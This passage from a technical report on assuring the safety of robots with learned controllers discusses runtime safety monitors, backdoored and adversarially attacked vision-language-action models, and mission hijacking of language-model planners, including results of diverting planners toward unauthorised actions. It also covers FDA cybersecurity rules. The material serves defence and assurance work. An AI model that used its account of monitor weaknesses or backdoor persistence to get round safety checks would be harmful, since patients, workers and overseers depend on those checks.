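| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Time needed to restart | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller can run | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| Worst attack tested | Switch off the fans after every restart | Turn on both heaters |
| Result | Never hit the surface, but made no progress | Stayed within its limits |

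The method suits slow processes much better than fast machines. Even with the longest safe time, the helicopter's main controller could run for at most 76% of each cycle. A robot that had to reload a model with billions of parameters would probably need far longer than 0.39 seconds to restart.

*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) reports a similar result for one simulated vehicle following another. It makes the pessimistic assumption that an attacker controls the main controller whenever it is online. Regular restarts stopped the attacker from closing the gap between the vehicles any further.

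Abdi and colleagues assume that the software in protected storage contains no malicious parts. If that software includes a model with a backdoor, the assumption is false, and each restart would reload the backdoor. The robot might still be safe, because the calculation allows for every possible command and the main controller is off while the backup controller runs. But the attack could resume after every restart, and the robot might never finish a job.

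### Four claims that the case must support

With such a design, an assurance case no longer needs to show that the learned controller behaves well, but it needs evidence for four other claims:

1. The monitor receives the machine's true state.
2. The monitor has the final say over what reaches the motors and brakes.
3. The monitor and the backup controller react in time.
4. They share no software, network or update path through which an attacker could get from the learned controller to them.

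Published attacks have broken some of these claims in real equipment, so a diagram with two separate boxes is not enough.

#### True state

A monitor cannot keep a robot away from a person without data on that person's position. In one of the helicopter tests, the attacker replaced the sensor readings inside the main controller, and the helicopter stayed safe. The backup controller took fresh readings after each restart. But Abdi and colleagues exclude attacks on the sensors themselves and say their guarantee does not hold if somebody jams them. Feng and colleagues describe sensor attacks that use false laser signals to impair obstacle detection or false GPS signals to corrupt a vehicle's position estimate.

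Adding a second copy of the same learned component helps little, because both copies can make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using a different algorithm or type of sensor. It also applies Simplex to perception, with a learned part and a safety part that cooperate, which may reduce unnecessary interruptions. If information flows from the learned part to the safety part, however, the safety case has to show that an attacker could not use that information to hide an obstacle.

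#### Control over the motors

*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes another weakness in the Raven II, the experimental surgical robot whose network connection researchers attacked in 2015. The robot's control software compared motor commands with fixed limits, but nothing checked the commands again before the motors carried them out. An attacker with access to the control computer could change a command after it had passed the check.

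In tests on the real robot, altered commands made the arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. Some of the jumps broke the robot's drive cables. The existing safety mechanisms stopped the robot only after the arm had moved. Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that unexpected movements caused by ordinary malfunctions have torn patients' tissue, and that a deliberate attack could look just like one of these accidents.

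One detector predicts how each command would move the robot's arm. If the predicted movement is too large, the detector withholds the command and triggers an emergency stop. It models only the three of the arm's seven joints that most affect the position of the instrument's tip. A prediction takes 0.011 milliseconds on average, well within the robot's 1-millisecond control cycle.

The detector identified and dealt with malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%. This is a useful improvement on fixed limits, but it would be weak support for a safety claim. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, and a safety case needs a separate rate for each, since a missed attack can injure the patient and a false alarm interrupts the operation. The Simplex proofs do not depend on recognising an attack. They require only that the machine can still recover from any command that reaches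 the motors.

The position of the check matters as much as its quality. In S3A, the check is the last step before the motor, so an intruder on the main computer cannot change a command after it has been checked. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture cannot be used on a system with no place to insert the monitor between the controller and the machine. This could be a problem for buyers of finished robots whose makers do not allow access to the motor control.

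#### Reaction time

A proof that the backup controller can stop an arm assumes particular speed limits and brake settings, so the safety case must also show that a compromised learned controller cannot change them.

The safety case also needs worst-case times. The 0.011 milliseconds for the Raven II detector is an average, so it does not show how long the detector takes in the rare cycles when the computer is busy with something else. *AuthGuard-R* notes that rare long pauses in its own checks on robot commands can harm control even when the average delay is small. The black-box version of Simplex handles this by setting a time limit for each check and continuing with the stored plan when the limit expires.

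#### Separation

Chemical plants have long had safety controllers that are separate from the ones that run the process, so an attacker who wanted to make a storage tank overflow would have to defeat both. In 2017 the Triton malware reached a petrochemical plant's safety controller, a Triconex system made by Schneider Electric. A safety controller can thus be a target too, even though it takes no action in normal operation.

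*If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) describes the attack on the Triconex system as sophisticated and stealthy, and says it required much time and skill. It argues that nobody would make such an effort except as a step towards something larger, such as a major accident. The system's threefold redundancy check revealed the intruders, apparently because they made a mistake.

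Redundancy of this kind mainly protects against random faults, which rarely affect all the channels in the same way. If an attacker changed all the channels consistently, the check might not detect the attack. The check caught this attack because the attacker made a mistake, and a safety case should not depend on the next attacker making a similar one.

According to StJohn-Green and Wetherill, at least one supplier has since advised customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network. Other suppliers have argued that safety and control functions can share a system and still be independent enough. StJohn-Green and Wetherill reply that this claim relies on assumptions about undiscovered vulnerabilities. Two functions on one system may be independent enough to protect against accidental faults and still share a flaw that gives an attacker access to both.

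The claim that safety functions are separate from the controller is stronger for ABB's IRB140 arm, which has a separate safety board, than for the YuMi, whose mode switch appeared to exist only in software.

Updates are another shared path. Mohan and colleagues assume that safety-critical systems receive updates rarely, from trusted engineers and never remotely. Many robots now receive updates over the internet, so this assumption would fail for them unless the safety controller were exempt. Their design makes this exemption practical because improvements go to the complex controller, while the safety logic can stay the same for years. They also suggest putting that logic on a chip that nobody can reprogram, but correcting a mistake in it would then mean replacing the chip.

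### When stopping is dangerous

The backup controller for a factory robot arm can usually just stop the arm, but other machines need a better plan. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road before stopping and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing place. A group of fixed-wing aircraft could circle without crossing each other's paths until people intervene. Circling is safe forever only in the mathematical model, because real aircraft run out of fuel.

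The laboratory helicopter is a simple example of a machine that cannot safely switch off, since it would hit the surface below. Its backup controller has to keep it in the air, which requires working sensors, motors and software when the main controller has failed. This makes it much harder to support the claim that the safe action works than it is for an arm with brakes that engage when the power goes off.

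A walking humanoid may be even harder. It can fall if its motors stop, and in Figure AI's Helix 02 the layer that keeps the robot balanced is a neural network. There may be no simple verified controller that could keep such a robot from falling mid-step. The black-box version of Simplex would allow a learned backup controller, but the monitor would then need an accurate model of the robot's contact with the floor and enough time to check each plan.

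A surgical robot can stop its arms and engage the brakes, but stopping can harm the patient, and Alemzadeh and colleagues count it among the harmful effects of an attack. Their own detector still relies on an emergency stop, which replaces a sudden jump of the instrument with an interruption. That is usually much better for the patient, but an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the operation would still succeed.

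The helicopter had a milder form of the same problem when it stayed in the air but made no progress. If people depend on a machine's service, the safety case also has to cover what happens when an attacker keeps the backup controller in charge, for instance how quickly a surgeon could finish the operation by hand.

### Safe movements in the wrong mission

A monitor protects only against dangers that somebody has specified. Mohan and colleagues illustrate this with the Stuxnet malware, which alternated between very high and very low motor speeds. A monitor with no rule about motor speed would not have stopped it.

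Even a complete set of physical safety rules would not stop the attacks in *AuthGuard-R*, which make the robot do the wrong job without breaking those rules. The paper calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking. The robot might take the wrong object, enter an off-limits room or record an unrequested video.

The proposed defence treats the language model that plans the robot's actions as an untrusted source of suggestions. An authorised person first approves and digitally signs a mission, which specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the limits, and an expiry time. The robot carries out a proposed action only if it passes two separate checks, one for compliance with the signed mission and one for physical safety. Text from the camera and speech from the microphone can inform the plan, but they cannot change the mission.

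The researchers tested this with two language models as planners, in 240 attempts to divert the robot from its mission. Some attacks used fixed wording, while in others a separate model adapted the wording to the planner's replies.

| Planner | Attack wording | Planner proposed an unauthorised action | Mission check rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
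| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adapted | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adapted | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners differed greatly in how many unauthorised actions they proposed, but the mission check rejected all 109. This perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the check compares each action with a fixed list and does not depend on assessing intentions. The variation between planners is more informative, because it means that a safety case relying on the planner's own caution would have to be redone whenever someone changed the model.

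The evaluation involved no robot or simulator. It tested for wrongful rejections with only seven legitimate actions. The check accepted all seven, but that is too few to rule out a wrongful rejection rate of about one in three. Hospital staff would look for ways around a check that often blocked legitimate work.

The defence still depends on people writing narrow, correct missions and on operators reading them before they sign. During development, the researchers meant to let the robot return to its base only when its battery was low, but they left this condition out of the mission. The check accepted a return because the mission allowed it, and rejected the same action after they added the condition.

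It also depends on much the same claims as Simplex. The researchers assume that an attacker cannot change the mission check, the signing key, the clock, the low-level controller or the system that estimates the robot's position. If that system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the check may approve an action in the wrong room. Like PROTEA, the check needs named actions. To use it with a vision-language-action model that outputs only joint movements, somebody would first have to build a trustworthy way to tell which object the arm is reaching for.

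## Evidence that a learned controller resists attack

Runtime monitors and mission checks make a safety case less dependent on the learned controller, but they rarely remove the dependence. In the welding cell, for example, the monitored stop does not prevent the gripper from releasing a workpiece in mid-swing. To claim that this will not happen, the safety case still needs evidence about the controller itself.

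Engineers can attack the model themselves, prove limits on how much its output can change, search it for backdoors, trace the origin of its data and weights, or hire specialists to try to break into the whole robot. Each of these methods supports a much narrower claim than "the controller resists attack".

### Testing with attacks

An adversarial test supports the claim that particular testers, with a stated level of access and effort, made one model fail in no more than a stated share of runs. The claim should include access and effort because results depend heavily on them. In one series of tests, Han and colleagues' black-box patches worked only about half the time when the team cut the number of queries to a sixteenth, so testers limited to fewer queries would have reported a much sturdier model. Skill probably matters too, since two teams got very different results from the same patch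 attack on π0-fast.

A successful attack disproves the claim that a controller resists attack. If every attack fails, that may show only that the testers were not good enough, and the controller may still be vulnerable to attacks they did not try or to attackers with more time.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers safety cases for learned components. It recommends that testers independent of the developers look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and that they keep their test data secret. Otherwise the developers could fix the failing examples without fixing the weakness behind them. Similarly, a model trained on the testers' adversarial patches may learn to ignore those patches and still fail on a new one.

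### Proofs about small changes

A certified robustness bound is a mathematical proof that no small change to an input can change a model's output. In the usual version, a classifier f is robust at an image x, within a distance η, if

f(y) = f(x) for every image y whose distance from x is at most η

Unlike any test, this covers every such image, including those from attacks not yet invented, but only in the neighbourhood of x.

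Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that holds as long as pixel values change by less than 0.06. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 15 of 255 brightness levels. The FreezeVLA attack changed each pixel by at most 4 levels, so a proof of this kind for a vision-language-action model would rule out that attack on the image it covers. The proof would not apply to a printed patch, because a patch can turn a white pixel black.

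Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, doubt that such proofs provide much confidence, because the choice of η is arbitrary and nobody can list all the images a machine will encounter. They add that attackers have little reason to keep their changes invisible when they could cover a stop sign. These objections seem right for a robot in a workplace, where a patch only has to look harmless. They are weaker when an attacker alters the image data and wants to escape notice.

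Proofs are more useful when they concern something physical. Researchers verified a neural network that gives steering advice to drones on a collision course, and showed that its alerts were consistent across whole regions of its inputs. Engineers can state what that network should do because its inputs are a few numbers, such as distances and angles. Specifying what a person looks like in a camera image is much harder.

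*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DeepCert that measures the change to an image as an amount of fog. In the paper's example, a stop-sign detector no longer meets its requirement once the fog level exceeds 0.5. If the vehicle never operates in thicker fog, engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough. This argument relies on known limits to the weather, so it does not apply to an attacker, who chooses how far to alter a scene.

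Model size is a further obstacle. Paterson and colleagues report that proofs of local robustness do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. Vision-language-action models can have billions of parameters, so an assurance case for one is unlikely to include such a proof.

### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor search that finds nothing shows only that the method used found no trigger of the kinds it can recognise. Ordinary performance tests are nearly useless for detecting backdoors, as the physical experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues showed. An attempt to remove a backdoor is also weak evidence that none remains, since that team's attack still succeeded in most runs after retraining on clean data.

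Inspecting the training data is more promising, because a person who compares each instruction with the recorded movement might notice a mismatch. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that experts check a random subset of the data, but the subset may need to be large. The physical experiment used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each task. An inspector who picked 20 of the 202 at random would miss both poisoned recordings 81% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would have to watch 157.

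At that point, a company might as well watch all 202. This is feasible for its own demonstrations, but not for the far larger collections that developers use to pretrain a model. The inspection therefore can't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the company bought it.

### Tracing data and weights

Provenance is the record of where data and weights came from and who has changed them. Signing protects part of that record. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature before loading the file. A valid signature is evidence that the file is exactly the one the key holder signed.

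This is good evidence that no one has swapped the model since evaluation, provided the check runs on hardware the attacker does not control. The strength of the evidence also depends on how well the company protects its keys, which was the weak point in the set-up process of Unitree's G1.

A signature does not protect against a backdoor planted before signing. In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, the developers save effort by starting from the weights of an autonomous truck's vision system. They argue that this is justified because their vehicle and the truck encounter similar scenes. To address attacks, the assurance case also needs to establish who trained the truck's network and who could have altered it.

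The signed file may also differ from what the robot runs. The developers in the example convert their network for a small onboard computer, which stores the weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on that computer. The converted file needs its own signature, or the signature will cover a different model from the one verified.

Mistakes in ordinary code can break the link too. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the code of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision system, and found many places where it failed to check data. These missing checks could cause it to load incorrect but plausible weights, even though the file on the disk would still have a valid signature.

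Some robots also keep a memory of past experience and use it in later decisions. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker who corrupts this memory can cause repeated unsafe behaviour. Such an attack does not change the controller's weights, so checking them would not detect it.

### Breaking into the whole robot

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. The result is evidence that they found certain routes into one version of the robot within an agreed time, and that the maker has closed them. The test covers much that an evaluation of the model would miss, including nearly all the weaknesses Huang, Li and colleagues found in Unitree's Go2.

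The test does not rule out attack routes that the specialists missed or that a later version introduces. Laflamme's attack on the G1, for instance, worked despite the protection Unitree had added to the set-up process. A report that the maker has fixed every known flaw is therefore weaker evidence of security than it sounds.

Many of these tests also stop once the testers have control of a computer. A safety case must cover what an intruder could do from there, for instance whether they could raise the speed limit or disable the protective stop.

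### How the guidance organises the evidence

AMLAS arranges evidence in six stages that follow the development of a model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces, which gives a good indication of the work involved. The last column below lists ways the attacks described earlier could undermine each stage. This column is not part of AMLAS.

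| Stage | Main evidence | How an attack could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | The requirements cover only accidental hazards |
| Requirements | Required performance and robustness, with a review or simulation | The robustness ranges include fog but no patches |
| Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team made them | Poisoned recordings meet the data requirements |
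| Learning | Log of design decisions; internal test results | The starting weights contain a backdoor |
| Verification | Independent tests and sometimes proofs | The trigger never appears in the test data |
| Deployment | Tests in the complete system; monitoring | An intruder alters the model or the monitored data |

AMLAS covers deliberate attack only briefly. Hawkins and colleagues count a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the model's output is. They also list adversarial behaviour, along with noise and complex surroundings, as a source of erroneous inputs, which the system must detect and respond to acceptably. The safety argument can sensibly treat an adversarial patch as one of these inputs, but the engineers have to get the description of the attacker from a separate security analysis.

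Robustness in AMLAS mostly concerns unintended variation. In the stop-sign example, the detector must maintain its performance across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction. These ranges give 1,728 combinations, and the developers need data for every one that can occur. Engineers can work through these combinations, but they can't list every adversarial patch an attacker might print.

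The guidance also fits vision-language-action models imperfectly. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say their main concern is traditional models rather than generative ones. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They point out that safety then depends on a whole sequence of actions, so engineers cannot simply mark each output as right or wrong. The same is true of a robot arm that follows a vision-language-action model. Their version replaces the three sets of data with plans for training, testing and verification. These plans often rely on a simulator, which an attacker could also tamper with.

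AMLAS covers only the learned component. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains how its results are used in SACE, York's method for making the safety case for a complete autonomous system, including conventional parts such as brakes and monitors. SACE also requires evidence that the system stays safe outside its intended operating conditions, and engineers could use that part of the case to address attacks that create such conditions.

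Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote Adelard's five templates for Dstl. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and changes over time. None is specifically about attack, but all use defeaters, which are explicit reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for it.

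Suppose an assurance case claims that a sensor detects people reliably. A demonstration that a printed patch hides people from the sensor is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself. The possibility that someone tampered with the test recordings is an undercutting defeater, because it casts doubt on the evidence, although the claim might still be true. The engineers must then address each defeater or weaken the claim. This method suits security well because engineers can treat attacks as challenges to particular claims, but they can address only the defeaters that somebody has thought of.

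The third version of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) lists objectives for the computation, the surrounding architecture and the complete machine, but leaves the structure of the argument to the engineers. One objective requires the system to tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs.

This objective would normally cover an adversarial patch, because the training data contains nothing like it, but not a backdoor trigger, because the attacker put it in the training data. A system could therefore meet the objective and still contain the backdoor. AMLAS suggests monitors that compare camera images with the training data, and these have the same weakness.

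The Club says that its objectives are not yet "proven through use". McDermid and colleagues, who developed a competing approach, add that generic frameworks like this one usually lack objective criteria for judging compliance. The criticism is fair, because the Club says that it sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and leaves users to justify their interpretation.

### What failure-free trials show

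Many safety claims ultimately depend on a number of trials in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes n trials without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

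The approximation is poor for small n. The mission check in *AuthGuard-R* accepted seven legitimate actions, for which the approximation gives a bound of 43% and the exact formula gives 35%. If one failure occurs in a long series of trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Showing that a robot has a very low failure rate takes a very large number of trials. If each hour counts as a trial, engineers would need three million hours without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours. Running continuously, one robot would take 342 years to complete those hours, and a thousand robots would take about four months, provided that they all ran the same model throughout.

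### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The bound applies to use only if the trials represent use. Let q be the share of runs in which a backdoor's trigger is present, p₀ the failure rate without the trigger, and p₁ the failure rate with it. The overall failure rate is

(1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁

In ordinary tests, q is practically zero, so even thousands of trials measure only p₀, but in use the attacker chooses q. In the physical experiment, trials without the trigger could not have shown how often the backdoored arm carried out the attacker's task, no matter how many were run.

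An attack can also violate the assumption that errors are independent. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian detector cannot meet its 80% accuracy target in every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. If the detector were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. But a patch on a pedestrian's coat is present in all five frames, so the detector could be wrong in all of them. Test runs that share a patch are not independent either, so 500 runs with one patch measure how well that patch works but provide little evidence about other patches.

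Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2019 that trials and experience alone were unlikely to establish an autonomous system's safety, especially when security threats are considered. Singh proves that tests ending at certification cannot bound the harm from an attacker who keeps access afterwards (*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026).

### When evidence expires

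All of this evidence applies only to one version of a robot at one time. If a company fine-tunes the model, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero because the earlier trials tested a different model. Other changes affect other parts of the assurance case.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Adversarial tests, proofs, backdoor searches, trial counts | Penetration tests of the network and set-up process |
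| Software patch | Penetration tests; sometimes tests of the model's output or speed | Signature on the weights |
| Newly discovered software flaw | Penetration tests; any claim that relies on the flawed part | Proofs about the model, if nobody has replaced it |
| Stronger attack on similar models | Adversarial tests, backdoor searches | Proofs within their stated limits; signatures |
| Stolen signing key | Signatures that the thief could have made | Tests of a protected copy of the weights |

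Safety and security engineers may disagree about when to install a patch. Paterson and colleagues require evidence that a newer software library still supports the safety requirements, and gathering it takes time. A security engineer may want to install the same update immediately because attackers already know about the flaw it fixes. Running the safety functions on separate hardware leaves engineers less to retest before they install the patch.

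The last three rows require no change to the robot. A penetration test records what its testers could find with the tools they had, and AI tools that find software flaws can make its results outdated sooner. Defenders can use the same tools to search for flaws more often.

The guidance requires engineers to reopen the case. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update and the system to monitor its key assumptions during operation. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that make the original requirements unsuitable. In one hospital application, an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer sometimes identified the cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. Nobody had foreseen this hazard, and discovering it led the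 team to re-examine the hazard analysis. A newly published attack could trigger the same kind of review, provided somebody is responsible for following the security research.

Paterson and colleagues say that how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life is still an open question. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) likewise criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully covering systems that learn or adapt in use. If a robot keeps learning in use, its evidence could become invalid even if nobody installs an update.

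Adelard's template for changes over time divides the problem into three claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The third is particularly important for security because an attacker who controls the update system can deliver a compromised model to every robot at once.

Evidence can also become inadequate as more robots are deployed. Bloomfield and colleagues observed in 2019 that developers of autonomous vehicles often get the technology working first and add security later. They warned that large-scale deployment brings stricter requirements, which developers need to consider in the early trials. An assurance case written for three laboratory prototypes may therefore need reopening when the company ships a thousand robots, even if the model is unchanged.

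## Medical device rules on cybersecurity and safety

The evidence in an assurance case expires, and the company selling the robot usually has to renew it. For medical devices, a regulator checks some of this work, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 29 March 2023, the FDA has applied section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which was written specifically for cybersecurity.

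The FDA explains how to comply in guidance that it revises often. The current version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dates from 3 February 2026. It replaced a June 2025 version, partly to match new quality-management rules that took effect on 2 February 2026. It was still the latest version in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but a maker that doesn't follow it must satisfy the law in another way.

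### What section 524B requires

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software that the maker has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and have technical features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. It includes devices with Bluetooth or with a USB port that only technicians use, because a device that can go online may end up online even if its maker did not intend it.

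An application to sell a cyber device must include:

1. A plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including how the maker will handle reports from outside researchers.
2. Processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. The maker must repair known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.
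3. A software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

The law does not set the length of the regular cycle. The FDA expects makers to justify the length they choose based on risk. It contrasts a connected thermometer with a connected surgical robot, which could do far more harm, but adds that an attacker might use the thermometer to reach more dangerous equipment.

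Weak security can keep a device off the market. Many makers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to withstand a recently discovered threat. If the maker could not show that the alarms would still be accurate, the FDA would probably reject the claim of equivalence, even if the older device also lacked that encryption.

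### From a threat model to a safety risk

The FDA recommends that makers start with a threat model of the whole medical device system, which includes hospital networks, other connected devices and update servers. Makers should state the model's assumptions. For example, they might assume that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The designers of the Raven II surgical robot trusted commands because they had the right format, which designers could not do under that assumption.

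The threat model should also cover supply, manufacturing, maintenance and disposal, so for a learned controller it should include the ways an attacker could plant a backdoor before the robot reaches a hospital.

Device makers carry out two risk assessments. The safety assessment follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and normally considers how likely harm is. The security assessment instead considers exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a vulnerability. The FDA's reason, which many researchers share, is that past data cannot predict how often people will attack.

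The security and safety risk assessments must be connected, because an attack can injure a patient. The FDA asks makers to submit their method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment, and to ensure that a measure against one kind of risk does not create another. It refers them to two industry documents, AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96, for details. The FDA gives no formula for converting exploitability into a probability of harm, which is sensible because nobody has a reliable one. Two makers could therefore start from the same vulnerability and arrive at different estimates of the safety risk.

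One of the FDA's examples shows why the transfer matters. If a clinician occasionally triggers a software error by accident and the effect is small, the maker may reasonably decide to leave the error in place. But an attacker could trigger the same error continuously, which might make it unacceptable. Similarly, a vision model might misread an unusual pattern that may almost never occur in an operating theatre but that anyone who knows about it can print.

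The FDA also recommends a "multi-patient harm view", a diagram and explanation of how the system would withstand an attack on many devices at once. If every bedside monitor on a network restarted together, a hospital might not have enough staff to watch all the patients. Surgical robots that receive the same model from one update server could also fail together.

### What the evidence covers

The FDA asks makers to state, for each component in the bill of materials, whether its supplier still maintains it and when support ends. Makers should also list every known vulnerability in the device and assess its effect on safety and security. For a robot, this would reveal an outdated library on the computer that runs the model. The recommended contents do not include training data or the origin of a model's weights, so a bill of materials could be complete even if the model was trained on poisoned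 demonstrations.

The FDA's recommended tests include feeding the device malformed and unexpected inputs, scanning it for known vulnerabilities, analysing its code, and checking whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses. Makers should also submit penetration test reports that state who the testers were, how independent they were, what they tested, for how long and by what methods. If an outside company did the testing, makers should submit that company's original report, not their own summary. Testing should continue after release, for example once a year.

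These tests mainly suit ordinary software. A maker could add tests with adversarial patches, but would have to decide which patches to use and how many failures to accept.

Several of the recommended design measures would help even if the model were compromised. The FDA advises device makers to protect critical functions even after an attacker has taken over part of the device, for example by isolating programs or using protected hardware. It describes this as a safety margin against undiscovered vulnerabilities. The Simplex architecture is based on similar reasoning.

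The FDA also recommends checking that incoming data stay within safe limits, and requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before the device carries out a potentially harmful command that it cannot otherwise authenticate. Requiring a switch press works well for dose changes on a pump, but it would be much less practical for a learned controller that sends new joint positions many times a second, because nobody could approve each one.

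### Threats to the model

The FDA addresses attacks on learned models more directly in its guidance on AI-enabled devices, but that guidance is still a draft. The 67-page document, published in January 2025, covers a device's whole life, from design to maintenance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

The draft's cybersecurity section lists data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false or altered training data, such as poisoned demonstrations, and model evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that a model will misjudge, such as adversarial patches. It also mentions stealing a model, extracting private data from it, and deliberately making it overfitted, biased or less accurate over time. A maker can work through this list when building a threat model, much as security analysts use STRIDE.

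The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. For fiscal 2026, it put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Until it is published, the only FDA advice that names these attacks on models, apart from the draft, will be what reviewers raise with individual makers. The general cybersecurity guidance states only that its security objectives also apply to devices containing AI.

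### Planned changes to a model

Makers of AI-enabled devices often want to retrain a model after approval, and a predetermined change control plan lets them do so. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what effects they may have, and the FDA reviews it with the original application. A maker with an approved plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The current final guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Eases Burden for AI-Enabled Medical Device Changes* (2025) names surgical robots among the devices that an earlier version of this guidance could affect.

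Every retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data, and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance barely addresses this risk. When a change requires a new application, the FDA asks for less documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that does not alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity.

That is reasonable for a corrected dosage formula, which a reviewer can read, but it describes retraining poorly, because new weights can contain a backdoor without altering anything else about the software. The maker would still have to provide a bill of materials and report any critical vulnerabilities, but it would not know about a successful backdoor. The FDA does say it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

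The change plan is therefore the best place to address the problem. In it, a maker could commit to recording who supplied each batch of data, inspecting each batch, and repeating the adversarial tests before release. If the plan only requires the new model to match the old one's accuracy on ordinary cases, a backdoored model could pass.

### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

The FDA has previously asked for safety assurance cases for infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and medicines into a patient's body. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency received about 56,000 reports of problems with the pumps, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. Many of the failures came from software errors, confusing controls and broken parts, not from attackers.

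In April 2010 the FDA proposed that makers submit a safety assurance case with each application for a new or significantly changed infusion pump. It kept this recommendation in its final guidance of December 2014. The industry body AAMI published TIR38, a guide to writing such cases, in the same year.

The FDA did not turn this into a general rule for devices. In its current cybersecurity guidance, it asks for reports, diagrams and test results, and mentions security assurance cases in a footnote about labelling standards. The FDA does want makers to trace each risk from the threat model through the risk assessment to the tests, which supplies many of the links in an assurance case but leaves out the argument. A reviewer can often supply that argument from experience for an encrypted connection, but this is harder for a learned controller.

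SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) notes that developers often start an assurance case with claims they cannot yet support and then collect evidence for them. It recommends a critical review that also looks for evidence against the claims, so that they do not become self-fulfilling. A manufacturer who needs a regulator's approval by a certain date has little incentive to look hard for evidence against its own claims.

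### An international specification for health software

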